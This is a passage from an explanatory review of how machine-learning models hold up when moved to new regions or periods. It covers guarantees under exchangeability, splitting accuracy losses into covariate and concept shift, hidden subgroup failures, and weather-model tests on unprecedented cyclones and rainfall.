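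When the lotteries are the same in every country, a method can memorise an answer for each one. People in a new country may value the lotteries differently, which is concept shift, but this worsens every method's predictions about equally. New lotteries are a covariate shift, and a method has to extrapolate to them. Suppose people value an even chance of $10 or nothing at $3. A decision tree trained only on that lottery predicts $3 for every other lottery, even one that always pays at least $10. Expected utility theory, fitted to the same valuation, predicts just under $11 for a lottery that pays $20 with a 10% chance and $10 otherwise.

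The researchers confirmed this by reversing the design. They took the 24 lotteries that all 30 countries shared, combined the answers from every country and treated each lottery as a domain. The theories outperformed the learning methods by more than in the main analysis.

Many of the forest's worst results may come from a few very narrow training sets. In three of the 44 pools, every lottery had the same two prizes and only the probabilities varied. Andrews and colleagues found that the single yes-or-no question that best predicted how much worse the forest would do than prospect theory was whether the larger prize varied in the training data. In the 129 pairs where it did not, the forest's error averaged 5.47 times prospect theory's. In the other 1,763 pairs, it averaged 1.43 times. Training on three pools at a time also narrowed the forest's range considerably, though the theories still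 transferred better.

The study is therefore evidence that a correct structure helps when training data cover only a small part of the possible inputs. It does not show that simple models generalize better than flexible ones in general. Developers may also be able to combine the two kinds of model. *Teaching Economics to the Machines*, a 2026 paper on option pricing, describes a neural network trained first on data simulated with an economic model and then on market data. The network outperformed both the economic model and networks trained on market data alone.

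### When the next domain is not like the others

The guarantees depend on exchangeability, which holds by design if the developer picks the target at random from the same population as the tested domains. Such random selection is rare. Researchers tend to run studies where data are easy to collect or where they expect a programme to work. Andrews and colleagues cite household energy-saving experiments whose sites differed from later ones in ways that affected the results.

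Years are a harder case, because they are exchangeable only if there is no predictable trend. A developer can check for a trend. Suppose a model trained on 2015 data is tested on each of the next five years, and its error rises every year. If the years were exchangeable, all 120 possible orders of the five errors would be equally likely, so a steady rise would have a probability of 1/120, or 0.8%. But finding no trend in five years is weak evidence that none exists, and no test on past years can rule out a sudden change in the next one.

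The lottery study fits the assumption poorly because 30 of its 44 pools come from one paper with nearly identical lotteries. Pairs within that paper account for 870 of the 1,892 transfer errors, or 46%, and they are easy transfers. The intervals are therefore probably too narrow for a pool from a new study with new lotteries. Andrews and colleagues repeated the analysis, treating each of the 14 papers as one domain, and again found that the learning methods transferred worse. But this reduces the number of domains from 44 to 14, which also weakens the guarantee.

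If the target is drawn differently, a developer can still get a guarantee by limiting how different it could be. Suppose each kind of domain is at most Γ times as common among future targets as among the tested domains, and at least 1/Γ times as common. The guarantee for the upper limit becomes

P(error ≤ U_Γ) ≥ τ(n − r)/(n + Γ²)

With Γ = 1 this is the earlier formula. The table uses τ = 0.95 and r = 1.

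| Domains tested | Γ = 1 | Γ = 2 | Γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 63% | 42% | 27% |
| 10 | 78% | 61% | 45% |
| 44 | 91% | 85% | 77% |

The limit also rises, because U_Γ is the 95th percentile under the least favourable weights allowed. In the invented matrix, Γ = 2 would let country D count four times as much as each other country. Its share of the test weight would rise from 25% to 57%, and the average transfer error from 1.38 to 1.68 tonnes.

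The developer has to choose Γ by judgement, since it cannot be determined from the tested domains. If the new region is of a kind the tests never included, such as the first desert country, no finite Γ is large enough and the guarantee no longer holds.

The ranking of two models can be robust even when neither model's own figure is. Andrews and colleagues found that prospect theory had a lower worst-case limit than the random forest for every value of Γ, on all three measures and at every quantile from the median up. In a stricter comparison, they gave both methods the same weights, chosen to favour the forest as much as possible. Prospect theory still had the lower normalised transfer error at every quantile above 0.866.

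### The average or the worst region?

In the invented matrix, the average transfer error is 1.38 tonnes, but for models transferred to D it is 2.07 tonnes. Which figure matters more depends on whom the errors affect. A trader who buys grain in all four countries can offset a bad forecast in one with good forecasts in the others. A relief agency that uses the forecasts to decide where to send food can't, because people in D gain nothing from accurate forecasts in A.

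An average can also make two methods look more alike than they are. In the lottery study, the random forest beat prospect theory in about 35% of pairs, usually by a small margin, but some of its losses were large. Its error ranged from about 0.9 times that of prospect theory at the 5th percentile to as much as 4.5 times at the 95th, with a maximum of 32.8 times. Someone who needs a tolerable result in every pool therefore has a much stronger reason to choose prospect theory than the 35% win rate alone would give.

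The worst score depends on how many regions the developer tests. The earlier formula for the best result expected from N worthless strategies also gives the worst score expected from N regions. For the crop-mapping model above, the expected worst score is about 67% with ten regions and about 64% with 45. A developer who tests more regions can expect to report a worse figure for the same model. Studies with different numbers of regions should compare a fixed percentile instead, though five regions are too few to estimate the 95th percentile.

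A single extreme case can also make the worst score useless as a forecast. Prospect theory's highest transfer error among the 1,892 pairs was $27,959, compared with a 95th percentile of $15.99, presumably because the prizes in some pools were far larger than in others. Its highest normalised transfer error was only 6.01, compared with 33.17 for the forest.

Small samples also distort comparisons between regions. With 25 test fields, a region's measured accuracy has a sampling error of nearly 9 points, so the region with the lowest score may just be the one with the fewest fields. Before treating a region as the worst, a developer should check whether its score is still low after allowing for this error.

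The worst region can also depend on the measure. In the New York police data, predictions were least accurate in the Bronx, but a model trained only on the Bronx did no better there. The Bronx would therefore rank badly on transfer error but well on transfer deterioration. Developers should rank regions by transfer error when deciding where not to use a model, and by transfer deterioration when deciding where to collect local data.

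## What does a fall in accuracy show, and what can an average hide?

Once a developer knows where a model does badly, they need to find out why. The region may have more of the cases the model already found hard, or the same inputs may go with different outcomes there. An average can also hide a problem, because a model that does better on average across a region may do worse for many of the people in it.

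### Splitting a fall in two

In an invented example, a model predicts which households are poor. It makes more errors in region B than in its source, region A.

| | Urban share | Urban error | Rural error | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Region A (source)** | 80% | 5% | 20% | 8% |
| **Region B (target)** | 40% | 10% | 25% | 19% |

If A had B's mix of households but kept its own error rates, the overall error would be

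0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 20% = 14%

Covariate shift, a change in the mix of inputs, accounts for 6 of the 11 points (the rise from 8% to 14%). Concept shift, a change in the relation between inputs and outcome, accounts for the other 5 (the rise from 14% to 19%).

The order of the two steps can affect how much of the rise in error is attributed to the mix and how much to the relation. It makes no difference here because the error rises by 5 points in both kinds of area. But if B's urban error were 15%, its overall error would be 21%. The mix would then account for 6 points and the relation for 7 if the mix were changed first, but the mix would account for 4 and the relation for 9 if the relation were changed first.

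The result also depends on the choice of groups. If B's rural households are more remote than A's, and remote households are harder to classify, some of the 5 points come from a change in the mix of households that an urban–rural split cannot show.

### A general method

With dozens of inputs, hardly any two households are alike, so a table of groups is no longer practical. Cai and colleagues use weights instead:

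1. Take equal numbers of records from the two regions, with outcomes, that the model did not train on.
2. Train a second model, a classifier, to guess from the inputs alone which region a record comes from.
3. Weight each record from A by the classifier's probability that it comes from B, and each record from B by the probability that it comes from A.
4. Compare the original model's average error on the two weighted sets.

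The weights give both sets the same mix of inputs. If p(x) and q(x) are the frequencies of input x in A and B, the shared mix is

s(x) ∝ p(x)q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

This mix gives more weight to inputs that are common in both regions, because only those can be used to test whether the relation has changed. In the poverty example, the shared mix is 64% urban. At that mix, the model's error is 10.4% in A and 15.4% in B, and these two figures let us split the fall in accuracy into three parts. The table compares these parts with those for the employment model that Cai and colleagues trained in West Virginia and tested in Maryland.

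| Change | Poverty example | West Virginia to Maryland |
|---|---|---|
| From the source's mix to the shared mix | 2.4 points | 0.8 points |
| From the source's relation to the target's | 5.0 points | 6.3 points |
| From the shared mix to the target's mix | 3.6 points | 1.4 points |
| Total | 11.0 points | 8.4 points |

The method correctly attributed most of the fall in Maryland to a change in the relation between inputs and outcome. Cai and colleagues had deliberately left education out of the inputs, and people tend to be better educated in Maryland than in West Virginia. When they added education back and retrained on West Virginia alone, accuracy in Maryland rose from 61% to 70%.

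The split gives less clear guidance on what to do when the mix has changed. In one test, researchers trained a model only on people aged 25 or under and applied it to the general population. Accuracy fell by 17.4 points, nearly all of it in the last part of the split, which covers people who are rare or absent in the training data. The remedy was to add training data from older people. In another test, the training data included older people but had too many young ones. Most of the fall (5.2 of 7.5 points) was again in the last part, but reweighting the existing data was enough to raise accuracy from 69% to 80%.

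The method becomes unreliable when the regions barely overlap. Suppose A is 99% urban and B is 1% urban, with 1,000 records from each. The 10 rural records from A then carry as much weight as its 990 urban ones, so the estimate depends on a few households. If the regions have no inputs in common, the split is not valid, as Cai and colleagues acknowledge. Little or no overlap is more likely when there are many inputs. The inputs in the forest biomass study revealed each square's rough location, and a classifier given inputs that detailed could probably tell two countries apart almost perfectly.

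The result also depends on how a model represents its inputs. Cai and colleagues compared two neural networks that classify land use from satellite images. Both were trained on images from before 2013 and tested on images from 2016 or later. One network was trained in the ordinary way, while the other was trained to compute features that were similar across the two periods. They applied the method to these features instead of the raw images.

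| | Fall from the mix | Fall from the relation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 7.4 points | 0.0 points | 7.4 points |
| Training to make the periods look alike | 1.7 points | 5.3 points | 7.0 points |

The special training removed most of the change in mix, but the same features now corresponded to different land uses in the two periods. The second network was no more accurate on the later images. A developer who measured only the change in mix would have thought the problem was mostly solved.

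### Which kind of shift dominates?

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, applied this method to tabular data, such as census records. Their benchmark, WhyShift, uses five datasets covering income, health coverage, house moves, road accidents and taxi rides. They examined 169 source-target pairs in which the accuracy of boosted trees fell by more than 8 percentage points. A change in the relation between inputs and outcome accounted for more than half of the fall in 87% of these pairs according to the paper's main analysis, or 80% according to its introduction.

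Liu and colleagues suggest that concept shift is common in tabular data because the tables omit important variables. A census form, for example, does not record the local economic conditions that affect a person's income, whereas a photograph usually contains most of what a person needs to name the object in it. The finding covers large falls in accuracy, mainly between US states, so it does not show that most smaller shifts are also concept shifts. The one natural shift over time that they highlight, in health coverage between 2010 and 2017, came mostly from a change in the mix of people.

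The researchers also looked for the people whose outcomes had changed most. They trained one income model for California and another for Puerto Rico, weighting both to the shared mix, and used a small decision tree to find where the predictions differed. The differences were large for college graduates in business and education jobs. A developer who can afford only a few hundred new records could start with a group like this instead of sampling the whole territory.

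Later work strengthens the case for diagnosing a shift before choosing a remedy. The 2024 revision of the paper, retitled *Rethinking Distribution Shifts*, covers 60,000 configurations of methods for handling imbalanced data or protecting against worst-case shifts, and finds that these did no better than ordinary methods. For the worst-case methods, the type of model and its settings mattered more than the size of the shift they were meant to withstand. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) extends the testing to 7,650 pairs of source and target and adds features from a language model to help predictors adapt.

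Liu (2025), in *Generalizable Machine Learning via Inductive Modeling of Distribution Shifts*, describes a way to look for weaknesses before accuracy falls, by finding the smallest change to the data that would raise a model's error to a chosen limit. The method was applied to two networks on income data, one trained to withstand corrupted inputs and the other to withstand changes in the mix of people. Neither was stable under the kind of change the other was trained to withstand.

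### Accuracy on the line

Developers usually have several models to choose from and few outcomes from the target. They could simply pick the most accurate model on the source if source accuracy reliably predicted target accuracy. Researchers have found this pattern in many benchmarks and call it "accuracy on the line", because a plot of target accuracy against source accuracy, with one point per model, forms roughly a straight line. The formal definition requires a single slope a and a small error ε such that, for every model f,

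|Φ⁻¹(source accuracy of f) − a × Φ⁻¹(target accuracy of f)| ≤ ε

The function Φ⁻¹, which also appeared in the formula for the best of many worthless strategies, stretches the accuracy scale near 0% and 100%, where further changes are harder to achieve.

A model's effective robustness is how far its target accuracy lies above the line. Suppose the line predicts 60% on the target for a model that scores 80% on the source, and 75% for one that scores 90%. A model that scores 80% on the source and 66% on the target has an effective robustness of 6 points. Another that scores 90% and 78% has only 3 points, but it is the better model to use in the target because it is more accurate there. Effective robustness is useful for finding training methods that do more than raise accuracy everywhere, but it is a poor basis for choosing a model to deploy.

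Liu and colleagues found that the straight-line relationship between source and target accuracy often disappears under concept shift. The table covers 22 methods with up to 200 settings each, and R² measures how well a straight line fits their accuracies.

| Task and shift | Fall in accuracy | Share from the relation | R² of the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, younger to older Californians | 11.2 points | 0% | 0.84 |
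| Health coverage, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 points | 13% | 0.75 |
| Accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 points | 60% | 0.04 |
| Health coverage, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 points | 62% | 0.38 |
| House moves, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 points | 82% | 0.37 |
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 points | 89% | 0.19 |
| Taxi rides, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 points | 100% | 0.51 |

The two shifts that came mainly from the mix have the best fits, and the researchers created one of them artificially by changing the proportions of younger and older people. Among the other five, a larger share from the relation does not mean a worse fit. Seven hand-picked shifts cannot establish a general rule, but they do show that choosing a model by its source accuracy can be unsafe. In the accident data, source accuracy was almost no help in predicting which model would do best in Oregon.

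### Benchmarks that may be too mild

A test will not expose a model that relies on a spurious correlation, meaning a pattern that helps on the source but does harm elsewhere, if that pattern still mostly holds in the target. Accuracy on the line seems to suggest that models seldom rely on such correlations, but Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that the benchmarks have this flaw.

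Stanford HAI's article about this work, *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, gives the example of a model that learns to recognise cows by the grass around them and camels by the sand. In the invented figures below, one model uses the animal's shape and is right 75% of the time, wherever the animal stands. The other uses only the background, so it is right whenever a cow stands on grass or a camel stands on sand.

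| Domain | Photographs with the expected background | Shape model | Background model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 95% | 75% | 95% |
| Mild target | 85% | 75% | 85% |
| Severe target | 60% | 75% | 60% |

On the mild target, the background model loses 10 points but still scores best. A developer who used this target as a benchmark would choose this model, which relies on a shortcut, and discover the mistake only in a place like the severe target.

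Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues derived the conditions under which a shift reveals this kind of dependence, and showed that accuracy on the line disappears under those conditions. In their audit, most leading datasets still had accuracy on the line, which suggests that their shifts are too mild to reveal such dependence. They recommend building benchmarks around events that change a pattern abruptly, such as a pandemic. The concern that shifts are too mild also arose in the dispute over causal inputs.

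Liu and colleagues report related evidence from five older tests of models trained on the largest demographic group and applied to the smallest. Each model's error was close to that of the best model for the smallest group, so these tests involved little concept shift.

But accuracy on the line does not prove that a benchmark is too mild, because it would also appear if the models had learned no harmful shortcuts. The right severity also depends on the test's purpose. The mild target is the better guide for a developer who expects to use the model in similar places. Benchmarks chosen because accuracy departs from the line would exaggerate how often that happens in practice.

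### Groups for which the better model does worse

The mild target contains a warning that its average hides. In the 15% of photographs with an unexpected background, the background model is always wrong, while the shape model is still right 75% of the time. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, developed a method called OODSelect to find such groups without knowing in advance what their members have in common:

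1. Train hundreds or thousands of varied models on the source, and measure each one's accuracy on held-out source data.
2. Record which target examples each model gets right.
3. Search for a subset of S target examples on which the models with higher source accuracy do worse.
4. Check the result with models that played no part in the search.

In step 3, every target example gets a weight between 0 and 1. The algorithm gradually adjusts the weights to minimise

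correlation + λ(S − sum of the weights)²

The correlation is between the models' source accuracy and their accuracy on the weighted examples. The second term keeps the subset close to the chosen size. The table gives the largest subset in each dataset with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower.

| Target data | Examples | Size of subset | Share of target | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% | 1,800 |
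| Online comments | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% | 710 |
| Tumour slides, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% | 944 |
| Photographs of objects | 2,656 | 800 | 30% | 4,200 |
| Tumour slides, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% | 944 |
| Wildlife photographs | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% | 2,980 |
| Sketches of objects | 3,929 | 250 | 6% | 2,804 |

For chest X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 on the whole target and −0.60 on the subset. The overall correlation can be positive even though the subset makes up 77% of the images, because correlation does not reflect the size of a change. Suppose accuracy falls from 76% to 74% on the subset and rises from 50% to 80% on the remaining images as we go from the worst source model to the best. Accuracy over the whole target rises from 70% to 75%. A reversed correlation may therefore mean a loss of only a percentage point or two for the people affected, so a developer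 should check the size of the loss before rejecting the model.

Salaudeen and colleagues tested several simpler explanations. The correlation stayed strongly positive in random subsets. It was close to zero on the examples that models most often got wrong, so the method was not just collecting difficult or mislabelled cases. The reversal for chest X-rays also persisted when the models used in the check had different architectures from those used in the search, although its strength changed.

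These checks use new models but the same target examples, so they show that the reversal is not limited to a few models, but not that the next hospital will have a similar group of patients. It is also hard to tell which patients belong to the group. A category of lung-lining abnormality appeared in 68% of the selected X-rays and 61% of all the target X-rays, a difference too small to identify the patients at risk. When the researchers asked AI models to describe what set the selected images apart, the answers were inconsistent.

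One version of the study's abstract says that accuracy on the line is "often" a result of combining different kinds of examples, while the published abstract says that it "can be". The published wording fits better, because the subset of sketches was very small and OODSelect is designed to find reversals. A worst-region score would miss these groups because their members are spread through a single target. Developers who know of relevant groups, such as patients with a particular condition, can compare models within each one, which takes much less computation than training thousands of models.

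Salaudeen and colleagues also tested vision-language models, which classify images without training on the source. On the selected subsets, these models' correlations stayed positive, ranging from 0.62 to 1.00. The researchers warn against treating this as evidence of robustness, because the source and target may both be new to the models, or may both have been in their pretraining data.

### Does distance predict the loss?

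All of these diagnoses need outcomes from the target. A developer could calculate a measure of distance before collecting any outcomes if it used only inputs or locations. *OT on the Map* tests one based on optimal transport, which pairs the records of one region with those of another so that the total difference between paired records is as small as possible. The measure can compare records by their distance in kilometres, by their images or captions, or by features that a pretrained model computes from their coordinates. That model learned which places look alike from geotagged photographs.

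The table shows how strongly distance is rank-correlated, across pairs of countries, with the accuracy lost relative to a locally trained model. A correlation of 1 would mean that ranking the pairs by distance gave the same order as ranking them by accuracy lost.

| Basis of distance | Flickr photographs | Flickr captions | Satellite images | Everyday objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kilometres | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
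| Images or text | 0.71 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.34 |
| Location features | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.33 |
| Images or text, plus location features | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.38 |

Distance in kilometres was the weakest measure on three of the four datasets. Location features, which also need only coordinates, did much better. But the best measure for each dataset accounted for only 19% to 56% of the variation in the loss, and it was not the same measure for every dataset.

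A rough ranking can still help in choosing training data. When the target was Brazil, China or the United States and the budget was 2,000 photographs, choosing source countries by any of the distances worked better than choosing them at random. For Brazil, the method based on location features selected nearby countries such as Argentina and Colombia, but also France and Portugal.

Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying geographic domain shift to decouple the geospatial transferability of human mobility*, studied models that predict how many people commute between neighbourhoods. They trained a separate model on each of 48 US states and tested it on counties in the other states, using 2,265 counties in all. They scored the models by the overlap between predicted and actual flows, where 1 is a perfect match. The best type of model averaged 0.60.

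They measured the distance between regions in two ways. Mutual information shift is how much a record's inputs reveal about which region it comes from, similar to what the classifier in Cai and colleagues' method captures. Moran shift is the difference between the source and target regions in how strongly similar neighbourhoods cluster together. All four types of model scored lower when mutual information shift was higher, and scored higher when the target was more clustered than the source (p < 0.001 for every association).

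However, with roughly 100,000 combinations of model and county, even a tiny association can be statistically significant. For the best type of model, the coefficients imply that a one-unit rise in mutual information shift lowers an average score by about 0.005. The choice of training state mattered more, since the average score ranged from about 0.58 to 0.65.

Transfer was also asymmetric. Models trained in states such as California and Florida generally did worse elsewhere than other states' models did in California and Florida, and in some pairs of states the two directions differed by up to 0.2. A distance that is the same in both directions cannot predict this difference. Zhou and colleagues introduced Moran shift partly because it depends on direction.

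Distance is therefore a reasonable way to shortlist training regions or decide where to test first, but not to forecast how far accuracy will fall. These measures don't use outcomes from the target, so they can't detect a change in how the inputs relate to the outcome. If region B had the same share of urban households as region A, the distance between them on that input would be zero, but the poverty model's error would still be 13% in B and 8% in A.

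## What have tests across regions found?

Moving a model to a new region can barely change its accuracy or can make its forecasts useless. In the best-documented tests, the distance between regions mattered less than whether the training data, from any region, included conditions like those in the new one. Weather models provide the clearest evidence, because researchers have removed strong storms in one ocean, or worldwide, from the training data and retrained the model.

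### Satellite images and tabular data

The WILDS collection, the source of the earlier wheat example, set the pattern for many later tests. In its land-use task, a model sorts satellite images into 62 types of building or land. Koh and colleagues trained an ordinary neural network on images from before 2013 and tested it on images from 2016 onward. It classified 53.0% of the test images correctly overall, but only 32.3% of those from Africa. The training data included Africa, though with far fewer images than Europe or the Americas, so the result doesn't show how the model would do in a region missing from its training data.

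The poverty task in WILDS holds out whole countries. The model estimates the wealth of African communities from satellite images, and the researchers compare its estimates with household surveys. The correlation was 0.82 for new places in the training countries and 0.78 in countries left out of training. Cities are generally richer than villages, so a model can reach a high correlation just by telling them apart. When the researchers scored urban and rural areas separately and took the worse of the two, the gap was larger, with a correlation of 0.57 in the training countries and 0.45 in the others.

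*OT on the Map* uses 152,196 of the land-use images, from 25 countries, to test models transferred from one country to another. It compares each transferred model with a local one, whereas WILDS gives no such comparison for its African figure.

Only some of the 15 tasks in TableShift, a 2023 benchmark for tabular data, test transfer between places. Gardner and colleagues held out a region of the United States for the income, food stamp and voting tasks, and whole schools for the task of predicting students' answers. Other tasks hold out a group of people, such as patients with one type of insurance, so an average over the benchmark does not measure geographic transfer. Robustness methods could narrow the gap between source and target accuracy, but they lowered accuracy on the source. Models that were more accurate on the source also tended to be more accurate on the target.

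### Hospitals

Another WILDS task is to detect tumour tissue in microscope images, half of which contain a tumour. Koh and colleagues trained a network on slides from three hospitals. It was right 93.2% of the time on other slides from those hospitals and 70.3% of the time at a hospital outside the training data. When the researchers repeated the training with different random starting weights, accuracy at the new hospital had a standard deviation of 6.4 points. A developer who trained the network only once could therefore have judged the method to be much better or much worse.

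A small local sample can sometimes make up for the performance a model loses in a new region. In the intensive-care study by Londschien and colleagues, data from fewer than 100 patients at a Chinese children's hospital were enough to match the best model trained elsewhere.

### Removing strong cyclones from a weather model

Most AI weather models learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of the world's past weather, and developers usually test them on later years. These tests don't hold out any region, and they include few storms stronger than any in the training data. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) built a harder test by editing the training data. A "gray swan" is an event that is physically possible but too rare to appear in the records.

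The researchers used FourCastNet, which predicts the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead and repeats this step to forecast several days. Stronger cyclones have lower central air pressure, so the researchers searched the training data, from 1979 to 2015, for times when pressure in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa). In ERA5, this corresponds roughly to Category 3 or above on the five-point hurricane scale. They then trained five versions of the model.

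| Version | Data removed from training |
|---|---|
| Full | None |
| No strong cyclones | All moments with a strong tropical cyclone anywhere, 25% of the data |
| Random removal | The same amount of data, but no strong cyclones |
| No Western Pacific | Moments with a strong cyclone in the tropical Western Pacific |
| No North Atlantic | Moments with a strong cyclone in the tropical North Atlantic |

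The researchers trained each version five times from different random starting weights, making 25 models. They tested the models on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023, running each model from 51 slightly different estimates of the starting weather. Each version therefore produced 255 forecasts for each storm and starting time.

Hurricane Lee's winds strengthened by about 140 km/h in a day in 2023. Nearly all forecasts from the full and random-removal versions predicted that Lee would reach Category 5, which in ERA5 means a pressure below 970 hPa, but about a day late. In every forecast from the version without strong cyclones, Lee weakened at first and then recovered slowly, and its pressure stayed above 980 hPa for all five days.

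The pattern was similar across the 20 storms. When the forecast began a day before a storm reached 988 hPa, the version trained without strong cyclones did fairly well for about a day, but then the predicted storm nearly stopped strengthening. When the forecast began with a storm already stronger than any in training, this version predicted that the storm would weaken. The random-removal version had lost just as much data and did about as well as the full one, so a shortage of data does not explain the failure.

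The usual scores would not have revealed this problem. The version trained without strong cyclones predicted global weather, the paths of the Category 5 storms and the strength of Category 1 and 2 storms about as accurately as the other versions. A cyclone's path depends mostly on large-scale winds, which are not rare. An emergency planner using this version would have known roughly where a Category 5 storm was heading but prepared for a much weaker one.

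### What the model learned from other oceans

The versions with strong cyclones missing from only one ocean did much better. The *Supporting Information* for Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) lists 13 test storms in the Western Pacific and four in the North Atlantic. The version with no strong Western Pacific cyclones correctly predicted that all 13 storms there would strengthen, and it matched the full version on three of them. The version with no strong North Atlantic cyclones also predicted that all four storms there would strengthen. Many of these forecasts reached pressures well below 970 hPa.

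FourCastNet could therefore apply what it had learned about strong cyclones in one ocean to another, even though features such as coastlines and mountains in its inputs reveal the location. It could not extrapolate from Category 1 and 2 storms to Category 5 storms. The training data without strong tropical cyclones still included many mid-latitude storms with equally low pressure, but these did not make up for the missing cyclones. Mid-latitude storms draw their energy from temperature contrasts instead of from heat released by condensing water, and their winds are arranged differently.

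Forecasts for the edited ocean were still generally worse than those of the full version. Sun and colleagues suggest that this may be because the edited training sets contained fewer strong storms. That is plausible for the Western Pacific, which accounted for about 51% of the data removed from the version without strong cyclones. It is a weaker explanation for the North Atlantic, which accounted for only about 9%, so some of what the model learns about strong cyclones may be specific to an ocean. Four storms are too few to settle this. A control that removed the same number of strong cyclones at random from all oceans would separate the effect of having fewer storms from the effect of having none in that ocean.

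The contrast also shows how a regional hold-out can mislead. If a model can still predict strong cyclones in one ocean after a developer removes them from that ocean's training data, it can handle storms that are unprecedented there, provided that similar ones have occurred elsewhere. The developer might wrongly conclude that it can also handle storms that are unprecedented everywhere.

The experiment covers one type of event and one model, first released in 2022. The researchers chose this model partly because it was cheap to train. They expected other models to have the same limitation because those models learn in a similar way, but did not test this.

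### Dubai's record rainfall

A storm in Dubai in April 2024 was a natural regional test. Rainfall averaged over a square 100 km wide around the city reached 60 mm in 12 hours, while the most in the training data for that area was 33 mm. In *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026) found that two newer models, GraphCast and AIFS, predicted a peak of more than 50 mm five days ahead. A third, FuXi, predicted only about 25 mm five days ahead, but 44 mm one day ahead.

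The models might have extrapolated from weaker storms in Dubai or learned from similar storms elsewhere, which the researchers call "translocation". To find out, they capped the rainfall of all similar storms outside the Dubai area at 30 mm per 12 hours, left the Dubai records unchanged, and continued training GraphCast on the edited data. After this training, the model's forecast for Dubai fell to slightly above 30 mm, although it still predicted the right pattern of winds and pressure, and its global accuracy hardly changed.

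This is good evidence that GraphCast's rainfall forecasts for Dubai depend on data from other places. But capping rainfall, unlike removing storms, gives the model false examples in which powerful storms produce only moderate rain. These examples could lower the forecast even if the original model could extrapolate. The cyclone experiment is cleaner because the researchers removed the strong storms and trained each version from scratch.

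Similar events in the training data do not guarantee a good forecast either. Sun and colleagues examined five extreme storms from 2020 to 2023 that brought 90 to 100 mm of rain in 12 hours, in the same band of latitudes as Dubai. GraphCast's training data contained a storm of the same kind with 126 mm, yet its five-day forecasts for the five storms peaked at 30 to 60 mm. The researchers attribute part of the shortfall to smoothing. Training penalizes a model twice for predicting a small patch of heavy rain in slightly the wrong place, once for the rain it misses and once for the rain it wrongly predicts, so the model learns to spread the rain out.

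### Newer cyclone models

More recent models are much better at forecasting cyclones. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) compared them with physics-based forecasts from the European weather centre, ECMWF. In about 90% of cases across 41 storms from 2025, Google DeepMind's FGN gave the storm's actual position a higher probability than ECMWF's system did. However, FGN and another AI model, GenCast, still tended to underestimate the strongest winds.

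These weak winds may reflect the training data more than an inability to extrapolate, since ERA5 understates cyclone winds. Chalumeau and colleagues found that both models kept a distribution of wind strengths close to ERA5's, even though their developers had further trained them on a second dataset with stronger winds.

Better data on cyclones can correct AI weather models' weak forecasts of cyclone strength. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes WeatherNext Cyclones, which learned from a dedicated cyclone database as well as from ordinary weather data. It forecasts storm strength better than specialised regional models do, and its developers have run it live since June 2025. These results do not contradict the removal experiment, because the training data included strong cyclones.

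### Rainfall on three continents

Global weather data are too coarse to show a local downpour, so researchers train models to fill in the detail using radar and rain gauge measurements. Much of Africa and South America has no such measurements, so models for those places have to be trained elsewhere. In *RainAtlas*, Lemaire, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) tested how well models trained in some regions work in others, using data from the United States, Europe and East Asia. They trained five types of model on one or two regions to turn rainfall on a 24 km grid into rainfall on a 2 km grid, then tested them on 2022 data from another region.

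The table shows the average target drop, which is the percentage increase in error compared with the same type of model trained in the test region. The error measure can handle models that predict a range of outcomes.

| Training data | Tested in Europe | Tested in East Asia |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 4.97% | 1.36% |
| The other foreign region (East Asia or Europe) | 12.57% | 6.89% |
| United States and the other foreign region | 5.44% | 2.09% |

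These losses are modest. One of the best models, a diffusion model, had an average error of 0.244 mm in Europe when trained there, compared with 0.382 mm for interpolating the coarse data. Adding 5% to the diffusion model's error would give 0.257 mm, still about a third lower than the error from interpolation.

The choice of training region mattered more than the number of regions. Adding US data to East Asian data more than halved the loss in Europe, but adding East Asian data to US data brought no benefit. Training on both other regions helped when models were tested on the United States. A score for how realistically rainfall varies between nearby squares was 6.25% worse for the diffusion model trained on Europe, 5.10% worse for the one trained on East Asia, and 1.21% worse for the one trained on both.

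Lemaire and colleagues suggest that the US data are strong because the country has the widest range of climates of the three regions and because its measurements come from a single radar network. The study cannot separate these two explanations because each region has its own measuring system, so part of the loss may come from changing instruments rather than climates.

The result also depends on which score is used. Models trained in the United States had only 1.36% more error in East Asia on average, but their score for the spatial pattern was 13.28% worse. Small differences in the table are unreliable because, for one type of model trained and tested in East Asia, the standard deviation of the error between training runs was 11% of the average error. Some combinations also had fewer than the planned three runs.

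As with transfer deterioration, a small relative loss is not enough to recommend a model. The SerpentFlow method lost little accuracy when tested outside its training region, but its error was 16% higher than the diffusion model's when both were trained and tested in Europe.

Results from three regions are also weak evidence about a fourth. Even if all four were exchangeable, the earlier formula would guarantee only a 50% chance that a model moved to or from the new region would have an error no higher than the worst one measured. A tropical region is probably not exchangeable with these three, because they are all in the Northern Hemisphere and have dense radar coverage. Lemaire and colleagues advise against using such models for flood warnings without local checks.

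### Commuting from east to west

Testing on a different region lowered the score much less in Huang, Zheng and colleagues' *GeoFlow* (2026), which describes a model of travel between the neighbourhoods of an area. Using commuting data for 2,252 areas of the United States, the researchers held out the western areas, then the eastern ones, then a random set of equal size. As in the earlier commuting study, the score is the overlap between the model's flows and the actual ones.

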